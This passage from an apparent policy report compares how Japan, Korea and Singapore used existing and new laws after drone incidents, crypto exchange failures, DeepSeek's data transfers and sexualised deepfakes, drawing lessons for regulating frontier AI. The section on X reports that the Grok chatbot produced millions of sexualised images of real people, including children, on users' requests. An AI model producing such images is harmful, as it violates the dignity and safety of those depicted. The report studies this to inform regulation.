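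The Financial Services Agency's improvement order required Coincheck to find the cause, prevent a repeat and protect its customers. Finance Minister Taro Aso explained the order the day after the agency issued it. The agency then sent inspectors without waiting for the company's written answer, which was due on 13 February. At the agency's *Press Conference by Taro Aso, Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Finance* (2018) on 2 February, Aso cited the article of the Payment Services Act that authorised the inspection, whereas in 2014 he had been unable to say which ministry was in charge of crypto-assets.

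The agency took until 8 March to reach firm conclusions about Coincheck's management. BloombergQuint's *Japan Expands Cryptocurrency Crackdown After Coincheck Hack* reports that it then told the company to revise its management structure "drastically". Coincheck had to make further changes before it could resume the trading it had halted. By late April the agency had issued improvement orders to 12 companies, five of which also had to suspend business.

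The agency's powers did not prevent the theft from Coincheck, which was not yet registered. The 2017 law let existing exchanges stay open while the agency considered their applications, because closing them suddenly might have hurt their customers. Then prices rose steeply. The agency's review, *仮想通貨交換業者等の検査・モニタリング 中間とりまとめ* (2018), found that the total assets of 17 exchanges had grown from 106.1 billion yen to 692.8 billion in a year. The average employee was responsible for 3.3 billion yen of customers' property. At least eight of the unregistered companies had too few people to run their computer systems and no plan for a cyberattack.

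Inspectors could have discovered most of this before the theft. The law already allowed inspections, but the agency was checking applications one by one when the industry outgrew its safeguards. A capability jump could put an AI regulator in the same position, with adequate powers but only enough staff for the previous year's problem.

New legislation remained slow even after the Coincheck hack. The Diet passed an amendment on 31 May 2019 that led to stricter rules on keeping customers' tokens offline, and it took effect on 1 May 2020, 826 days after the hack. Most recently, on 15 July 2026, the Diet moved crypto-assets under the law that governs shares and other securities. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Boost Crypto Assets Regulation* (2026) reports that an unregistered trader can now face ten years in prison, up from three.

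### FTX and the value of a local subsidiary

The international exchange FTX stopped paying out customers' money on 8 November 2022. Two days later, the Japanese authorities ordered its local subsidiary, FTX Japan, to suspend services until 9 December and accept no new customer assets, as Bloomberg's *Japan Cracks Down on Local FTX Unit, Freezing Exchange Activity* (2022) reports. Officials acted because they doubted the credit of the parent company, which filed for bankruptcy the day after the order.

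The Financial Services Agency also ordered FTX Japan to keep its assets in Japan (*Administrative Actions Against FTX Japan, Inc*, 2022). That order mattered most to customers because it stopped the failing parent company from taking the money. The agency could issue it only because FTX Japan was registered as a securities firm as well as a crypto exchange, and the power came from securities law. Customers in Japan could start withdrawing their money in February 2023, while most FTX customers elsewhere waited for the bankruptcy court.

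FTX's customers in Singapore had no such protection. MAS, the country's financial regulator, was respected and had a modern statute. But it explained on 21 November 2022 that it could not have set their assets aside, because FTX had no Singapore licence and operated from abroad.

Japan was in the same position with foreign exchanges that had no local business. By April 2018, the Financial Services Agency had sent warning letters to two overseas companies that served Japanese customers without registering, and published their names. It could do little else. The agency noted in its review that hardly any other country yet licensed or registered crypto exchanges, so it often had no foreign regulator to ask for help.

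### Korea and Singapore after the failures of 2022

Korea's big test was the collapse of TerraUSD, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. TerraUSD and a companion token, Luna, lost their value within days from 9 May 2022. Investors worldwide lost about $40 billion, and some 280,000 Koreans held the tokens. The issuer, Terraform Labs, had a Korean founder, Do Kwon, but was registered in Singapore.

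Korea had required exchanges to register since 2021 under a law against money laundering, but that law did little to protect investors from a worthless token. On 17 May, day 8, the head of the Financial Services Commission, Koh Seung-beom, told legislators that the commission was monitoring the market but had little legal basis for doing more. In June the five largest exchanges agreed on voluntary common rules for listing and removing tokens. Prosecutors could go further because fraud was already a crime. They searched exchanges in July and obtained a warrant for Kwon's arrest in September, but Kwon had already left Singapore. Police in Montenegro arrested Kwon in March 2023.

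Korea's National Assembly passed the Virtual Asset User Protection Act on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 19 July 2024, day 802. Exchanges must keep customers' cash at a bank and at least 80% of their tokens offline. The Act also bans market manipulation and lets financial regulators inspect exchanges for breaches. As with the AI Basic Act, the government had about a year after promulgation to write the detailed rules.

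When TerraUSD failed, Singapore already had the Payment Services Act, which Parliament passed in January 2019 and which came into force a year later. The Act required exchanges to get a licence, but its rules for crypto services mostly covered money laundering and terrorist financing. The failures of 2022 showed that companies could also lose or gamble with their customers' assets. Several of the failed companies had Singapore connections, including the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital. MAS reprimanded the fund on 30 June, day 52, though for earlier breaches such as giving false information.

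MAS proposed rules to protect users on 26 October 2022 and announced the main ones in July 2023. Exchanges must keep customers' assets separate and may not lend out ordinary investors' assets. The separation rules took effect on 4 October 2024, day 879. MAS could write them without a new vote because Parliament had approved an amendment giving it the necessary power in January 2021, more than a year before the crisis. But the government did not bring that amendment into force until April 2024, so MAS could not use the power before then.

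### What made some responses fast

Days in the table run from the triggering event, except for Singapore's drone law, which had no single trigger.

| Country and event | First official act | First binding order to a company or owner | New rules approved | New rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: drone found, 22 April 2015 | Ministries meet, day 2 | None before the new law | Day 135 | 10 December 2015, day 232 |
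| Singapore: minor drone incidents from April 2014 | Bill introduced, 13 April 2015 | Not applicable | 28 days after introduction | 1 June 2015, 49 days after introduction |
| Japan: Mt. Gox files for protection, 28 February 2014 | Minister comments, day 0 | None before the new law | Day 817 | 1 April 2017, day 1,128 |
| Japan: Coincheck theft, 26 January 2018 | Warning, day 0 | Order to report, day 0 | Day 490 | 1 May 2020, day 826 |
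| Japan: FTX stops withdrawals, 8 November 2022 | Orders to FTX Japan, day 2 | Suspension, day 2 | Not needed for the orders | Not needed for the orders |
| Korea: TerraUSD collapses, from 9 May 2022 | Regulator answers legislators, day 8 | None to protect users before the new law | Day 417 | 19 July 2024, day 802 |
| Singapore: the same collapse | Reprimand of a hedge fund, day 52 | None announced to protect users | Day 420 | 4 October 2024, day 879 |

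One explanation for these differences is that a government's speed depends mainly on whether it already has legal powers and a named regulator, and much less on whether it prefers guidelines or statutes. Mt. Gox and Coincheck are the best test of this. Both were Tokyo exchanges that lost huge numbers of customers' tokens, and Aso was finance minister both times. The main legal change between the two cases was the 2017 law, and the wait for a binding order fell from more than three years to less than a day. Coincheck had far more Japanese victims, which would have hurried officials in any case, but public anger could not have given the agency the right to inspect in 2014.

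The choice between guidelines and statute still matters, though, but it matters years before the emergency, because existing powers can come only from an earlier statute. Japan's financial regulator also used detailed guidelines to tell its staff how to supervise crypto-asset exchanges. These worked well because a company that ignored the underlying duties could expect an order.

Regulators' powers must also fit the harm. In 2022 Korea had a named regulator and a registration system, but neither could do much for people who had bought a worthless token. Singapore's licensing system did little to help FTX's customers because FTX had no licence there. Korea's AI Basic Act is similarly weak against a model that is skilled at hacking.

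Having a regulator did not make new rules much faster either. The three sets of crypto rules that followed Coincheck and TerraUSD took 802, 826 and 879 days, although all three countries had a regulator by then. Japan's drone law took 232 days with no existing powers. Drones clearly fell under the transport ministry, the incident had embarrassed the Prime Minister, and the bill was short. Seven cases are too few to tell how much each factor mattered, but a clearly responsible ministry and a modest first bill seem to help whether or not the government already has powers.

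### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

Singapore can act against a drone flying over its territory because the drone is physically there. An inspector can order the operator to land it, and the authorities can bring it down if the operator refuses. Japan could likewise freeze FTX Japan's assets because they were in Japan. A frontier model usually runs on servers abroad, and its developer's Tokyo or Seoul office may have nothing that officials could usefully seize. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary, like FTX Japan, is a local company that can receive an order. But the order against FTX Japan worked because the subsidiary held the assets that customers needed to protect, whereas a sales office does not hold the model.

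Foreign exchanges without a local licence therefore resemble frontier developers more closely than Coincheck does. Both Japan and Singapore handled these exchanges badly, with Japan sending letters and Singapore explaining why it could not help. The Terraform case is a warning to Korea in particular, because prosecutors had a valid arrest warrant but still had to wait for another country to catch the founder.

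The harm was also easy to see. Coincheck knew within hours roughly how much it had lost, and nobody disputed that the drone was on the roof. After the Mythos announcement, officials had test results, a developer's claims and no confirmed victims. The Financial Services Agency probably would not have ordered Coincheck to change its management on 25 January 2018, the day before the theft, though the company had the same weaknesses then. Singapore's drone law is the encouraging exception, since its government acted on incidents that had hurt nobody. But those incidents were physical events that police could investigate, whereas officials must take more on trust when the evidence is a high score in a simulated attack.

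Drones also improved slowly enough for a simple threshold to last. Japan kept its 200-gram limit for almost seven years before lowering it to 100 grams in 2022. By contrast, Korea's compute threshold for AI began to miss frontier models within a year of taking effect.

Frontier AI is easier to regulate than drones or crypto-assets in one respect, because only a handful of developers make frontier models and officials already know who they are. Singapore had to deal with thousands of drone flights, and Japan with 32 exchanges and about 100 more companies that wanted to open one. A government could require each developer to register before offering its models in the country, as Japan required of exchanges. The lesson from Coincheck would be to set a firm deadline for existing companies to qualify, so that they could not keep operating on a pending application while their models improved.

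## DeepSeek and synthetic images: how existing powers were used against AI services

Regulators dealt with Coincheck and FTX Japan under laws written for financial companies. When AI services caused trouble in Japan, Korea and Singapore, officials mostly had to use laws on privacy, crime, online content and elections. They often got results within weeks, but some of those results came from requests that a company could have refused, or from pressure by other countries.

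### Korea's pause on DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched Western competitors at a fraction of the cost, as Fortune (2025) reported. The release surprised both governments and investors, which makes it the closest of these cases to a capability jump. But Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, led the country's response, and it focused on what happened to users' data.

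| Date in 2025 | Days after R1's release | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 11 | Commission sends DeepSeek written questions |
| 10 February | 21 | DeepSeek appoints a representative in Korea |
| 15 February | 26 | New downloads stop |
| 23 April | 93 | Commission adopts its findings and conditions |
| 28 April | 98 | Downloads resume |

The legal basis was the Personal Information Protection Act, which requires a company to have users' consent or another legal ground before it sends their data abroad. The commission's tests had shown the app passing data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It expected the fixes to take considerable time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service until they were finished, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. DeepSeek agreed. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's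 AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that the apps disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean stores that Saturday evening.

The pause was therefore voluntary, but the Act lets the commission order a company to stop processing data and fine it up to 3% of its turnover if an investigation establishes a breach. DeepSeek had already admitted shortcomings under Korean law, so it could expect to lose a formal case. It also wanted to keep its Korean users, and its new representative gave the commission someone to negotiate with.

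Italy's privacy regulator had acted faster. On 30 January, 16 days before the Korean pause, it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. The Korean approach was slower but led to detailed changes. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent. The data sent to one of the Chinese companies, a ByteDance affiliate, included what users typed. DeepSeek ended that transfer on 10 April. The commission then recommended that DeepSeek delete the text already sent and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Under the Act, a company that accepts such a recommendation has the same obligations as if the commission had ordered it to comply, so these conditions became binding on DeepSeek.

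During the 72-day pause, people who already had the app could keep using it, and ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) notes that the website stayed open. The commission could only advise existing users not to enter personal information. DeepSeek had also published the R1 model for anyone to download and run. The pause therefore protected some people's data but hardly affected who could use the model. If DeepSeek had kept the data in Seoul under a proper privacy policy, the commission would have had no grounds to seek a pause.

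In early February, Korea's defence, foreign and industry ministries blocked DeepSeek on their work computers to protect their own data. They did not need to wait for the commission, because a government needs no special power to decide what its own staff may use.

Japan's privacy regulator published a notice on 3 February, day 14, warning that DeepSeek stored data in China, where Chinese law applies. Three days later, officials told ministries to be careful about using such services for government work. If the regulator had found a breach, it could have issued a recommendation and then an order, but it announced neither. Singapore announced no restriction on the app. Its best-known legal action connected to DeepSeek concerned hardware. On 27 February, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over computer servers, in a case that press reports linked to the supply of advanced American chips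 to the company.

### Korea changed its criminal law in 30 days

In August 2024, Korean newspapers reported that Telegram users were making and trading fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and soldiers. One channel had about 220,000 members. President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a thorough investigation on 27 August, and the police began a seven-month crackdown the next day. The National Assembly amended the law on sexual crimes on 26 September, 30 days after the president's statement. The amendment took effect on 16 October, 50 days after the statement.

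Korea had made it a crime in 2020 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult, but prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute it. The amendment removed that condition and raised the maximum prison term from five years to seven. It also made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch such material, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won.

The Assembly could move quickly because it was changing a few clauses of an existing offence. Police and courts already knew how to apply the rest, no company had to build anything, and hardly anyone would lobby against a ban on watching such images. Even so, the judiciary committee inserted the word "knowingly" into the new offence, and critics feared that suspects would claim ignorance. The Assembly removed the word the following day, just before the final vote. A mistake in a law on frontier models would be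 harder to spot that quickly, since few legislators could judge the technical terms.

The amendment was aimed at people in Korea, whom the police could arrest. By the end of March 2025 they had caught 963 suspects, 669 of them teenagers. The police had also opened a preliminary investigation into whether Telegram had abetted the crimes, but the company operates from abroad and they had little means of enforcing a Korean decision against it. Telegram did cooperate with Korea's content regulator, which reported on 3 September 2024 that the company had deleted 25 videos at its request and apologised. French police had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, on 24 August, which probably did more to make the company cooperate than any threat the Korean government could make.

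### Singapore's election law came before any scandal

Singapore's government introduced a bill against manipulated election content on 9 September 2024, during Korea's scandal. Parliament passed it 36 days later, on 15 October, which is about as long as Korea's parliament took. Singapore had no domestic crisis and acted because an election was approaching. The election was held on 3 May 2025, 200 days after the vote.

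The law bans realistic digital content that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something. It applies from the formal start of an election until the polls close, and covers material made with AI or with ordinary editing software. Officials can order a platform to remove the content or block it in Singapore, and a social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 1 million Singapore dollars. The authorities do not appear to have announced any such order during the 2025 campaign, so it is unclear how fast a foreign platform would obey one.

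Korea had done something similar in December 2023, when it banned deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. In both countries, legislators had seen fake recordings of politicians in elections abroad and could describe exactly what they wanted to prohibit. They also had a deadline because an election was approaching. But capability jumps have no scheduled date, and legislators may not know which ability will arrive next.

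### Japan's first studies under Article 16

Japan looked into sexual deepfakes before the Grok scandal. The Cabinet Office made them one of the first two subjects it studied under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which allows the government to collect information and give guidance. It began before the new AI headquarters was set up and presented results in September 2025.

Japan's Cabinet Office examined about 50 web applications that reportedly produced sexual deepfakes. Only a few could still do so, because the cloud companies hosting the others had responded to breaches of their terms of use by suspending the applications or warning the operators to remove the function, so these companies had done more to stop the abuse than any ministry. Programs that people run on their own computers were a harder problem, because no hosting company could withdraw them once they were downloaded. More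 than 10,000 programs for making images or video were available online. Some could make sexual deepfakes, and simple instructions had spread, so even school pupils could use them.

A victim support group also told the Cabinet Office that targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. The group had received more reports in March and April, probably because people were misusing photographs from graduation albums. Much of the material circulated in closed online groups, so officials doubted they had seen the full extent of it.

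The other study was about AI in hiring and staff evaluation. According to a survey it cited, 22% of people in their early twenties who had looked for work had been interviewed by AI. The officials spoke to several developers and employers and found no major problem, although they suspected that some newer interview products were designed with too little attention to fairness. Companies that agree to speak to officials are probably among the more careful ones, so this is fairly weak reassurance.

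Both studies were assessments, and neither led directly to an order. Cabinet Office papers from the same period set out plans for more such studies, including work on the safety measures of AI developers. The deepfake study correctly identified a danger that was about to grow. It concluded that ministries should keep monitoring the situation and consider what measures were needed. Just over three months later, the images appeared on one of the country's most popular social networks.

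### What the three governments asked of X

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The nonprofit based these figures on a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. Only about 100 images in the sample were sexualised images of children, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000.

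The three governments had different powers over X, and asked for different things.

| Country | What it asked X for | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | A plan to protect minors | A youth protection officer and annual reports; prosecution of users who make, keep or watch sexual deepfakes |
| Japan | Immediate improvements, answers about safeguards, and a plan | Nothing under the AI Promotion Act; some duties on handling harmful posts under a platform law |
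| Singapore | Cooperation on harmful content | Blocking of the worst content in Singapore; a fine of up to 1 million Singapore dollars for breaking the online safety code |

Korea's media regulator made its request on 14 January. On 16 January, Japan's minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements but received no reply. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that Onoda was ready to examine "all possible options, including legal measures". Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reports that officials had also sent written questions about how X protected people's privacy and likenesses.

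Japan's request to X was probably ordinary persuasion rather than the country's first enforcement action under Article 16. A Kyodo story carried by Bernama (2026) reports that the government "may issue guidance based on the AI law" if X did not improve, so guidance under the Act was a possible next step. The written questions might count as collecting information under Article 16, but that would make little practical difference because X could ignore them without penalty. The government does not appear to have announced any formal guidance to X afterwards.

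Formal guidance would have carried no penalty either, although the lawyers' guide Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that the government may publish information about a breach. In April 2026, two members of the government's expert panel drew different lessons about Article 16, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, wanted the government to use its existing power to investigate more readily against serious violations of rights. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, pointed out that this power relied on voluntary answers and thought the Act itself needed continual improvement. X's silence in January supports Ikegai's view, because a faster request would still not have obliged X to answer.

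Japan has a stronger law for social networks. In July 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued formal recommendations to X, Google and three other entities, and demanded reports from them, because they had not published information that the Information Distribution Platform Act requires. The ministry can follow a recommendation with an order, and disobeying an order is an offence. But the Act covers how platforms handle posts and complaints, so it could help a victim get an image taken down from X but does not regulate whether Grok can make the image.

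Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, said on 20 January that it was "engaging" X. A member of Parliament, He Ting Ru, asked whether any investigations had led to directions against the company and whether the government would consider banning Grok. MDDI (2026) replied on 3 February that the police had received no reports about such images from Grok and that X had taken measures worldwide. The reply addressed neither directions nor a ban. Malaysia and Indonesia had already restricted access to Grok by then, so a government in the region could do more than talk to the company.

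IMDA was firmer with X two months later. On 31 March it issued a letter of caution about child sexual abuse material linked to Singapore, not about Grok. Cases of this material had risen from 33 in 2024 to 73 in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority issued letter of caution to X* (2026) reports that X removed the material only after IMDA pointed it out. Singapore Law Watch reports that IMDA threatened further steps, including a fine, and that X accepted the findings. By then IMDA could cite a year of counted cases against X, whereas in January it was dealing with a new kind of misuse and the police had received no local complaints.

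### What X changed, and why

X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January, although The Star reports that other users could still edit images. On 14 January, xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This restriction also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

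That was before Japan and Singapore had publicly mentioned their contacts with the company, and only hours after Korea's request. Pressure from Britain is a more plausible cause. Its online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Several countries had also blocked Grok, and xAI said it would disable certain images in places where they were illegal. The three Asian governments may have added to the pressure, but they mainly benefited from a change that X made for everyone.

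The change was only partial. The French nonprofit AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. However, users could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app. Months later, WIRED journalists found sexualised deepfakes of famous women among public images made with Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. ITmedia NEWS's *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴 Grokの性的画像生成で* (2026) reports that the US states of Oregon and Virginia sued xAI's owner, SpaceX, and others over such images in November 2026. A government that relies on the global effect of another country's investigation must also accept any gaps the company leaves.

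### Why the same laws are weak against a dangerous capability

Officials can act within weeks under existing privacy, criminal and election laws once people can see the harm. A regulator can trace the data that an app sends abroad, and a prosecutor can show a court a fake image. But officials could use these laws only because they prohibit particular conduct or content, and a model's ability to break into a company's network is neither. A developer can build, test and sell a model with that ability without committing any of the offences in this section, and the first clear breach may be an attack by someone else.

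Grok's image generator, for example, had offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content since August 2025, and the Japanese study of September had described how easily AI could make sexual deepfakes. Officials in all three countries thus had months to recognise the danger, but they made their requests in January, after millions of images had appeared. According to 日本時事新聞, one participant in Japan's working group later objected that Article 16 assumes somebody's rights have already been violated.

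Singapore's election law is the best example of a government creating binding powers before fake videos had harmed anyone in the country. But officials can order a fake video's removal only after someone has published it. An equivalent law for dangerous models would have to specify a capability that a test can measure, and require the developer to act on the result before release. The Japanese government's plan to impose safety duties on providers of advanced AI is an attempt at this.

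Acting within weeks also helps less when a single use can do great damage. Each synthetic image harms someone, but a block on day 20 still protects everyone whom users would have targeted on day 21. DeepSeek could delete the data it had sent to ByteDance's affiliate, even if nobody could be sure that no copies remained. But if an attacker uses a new model to shut down a hospital's systems, most of the harm may happen on the first day, and an order to the developer three weeks later would not help the patients who were there.
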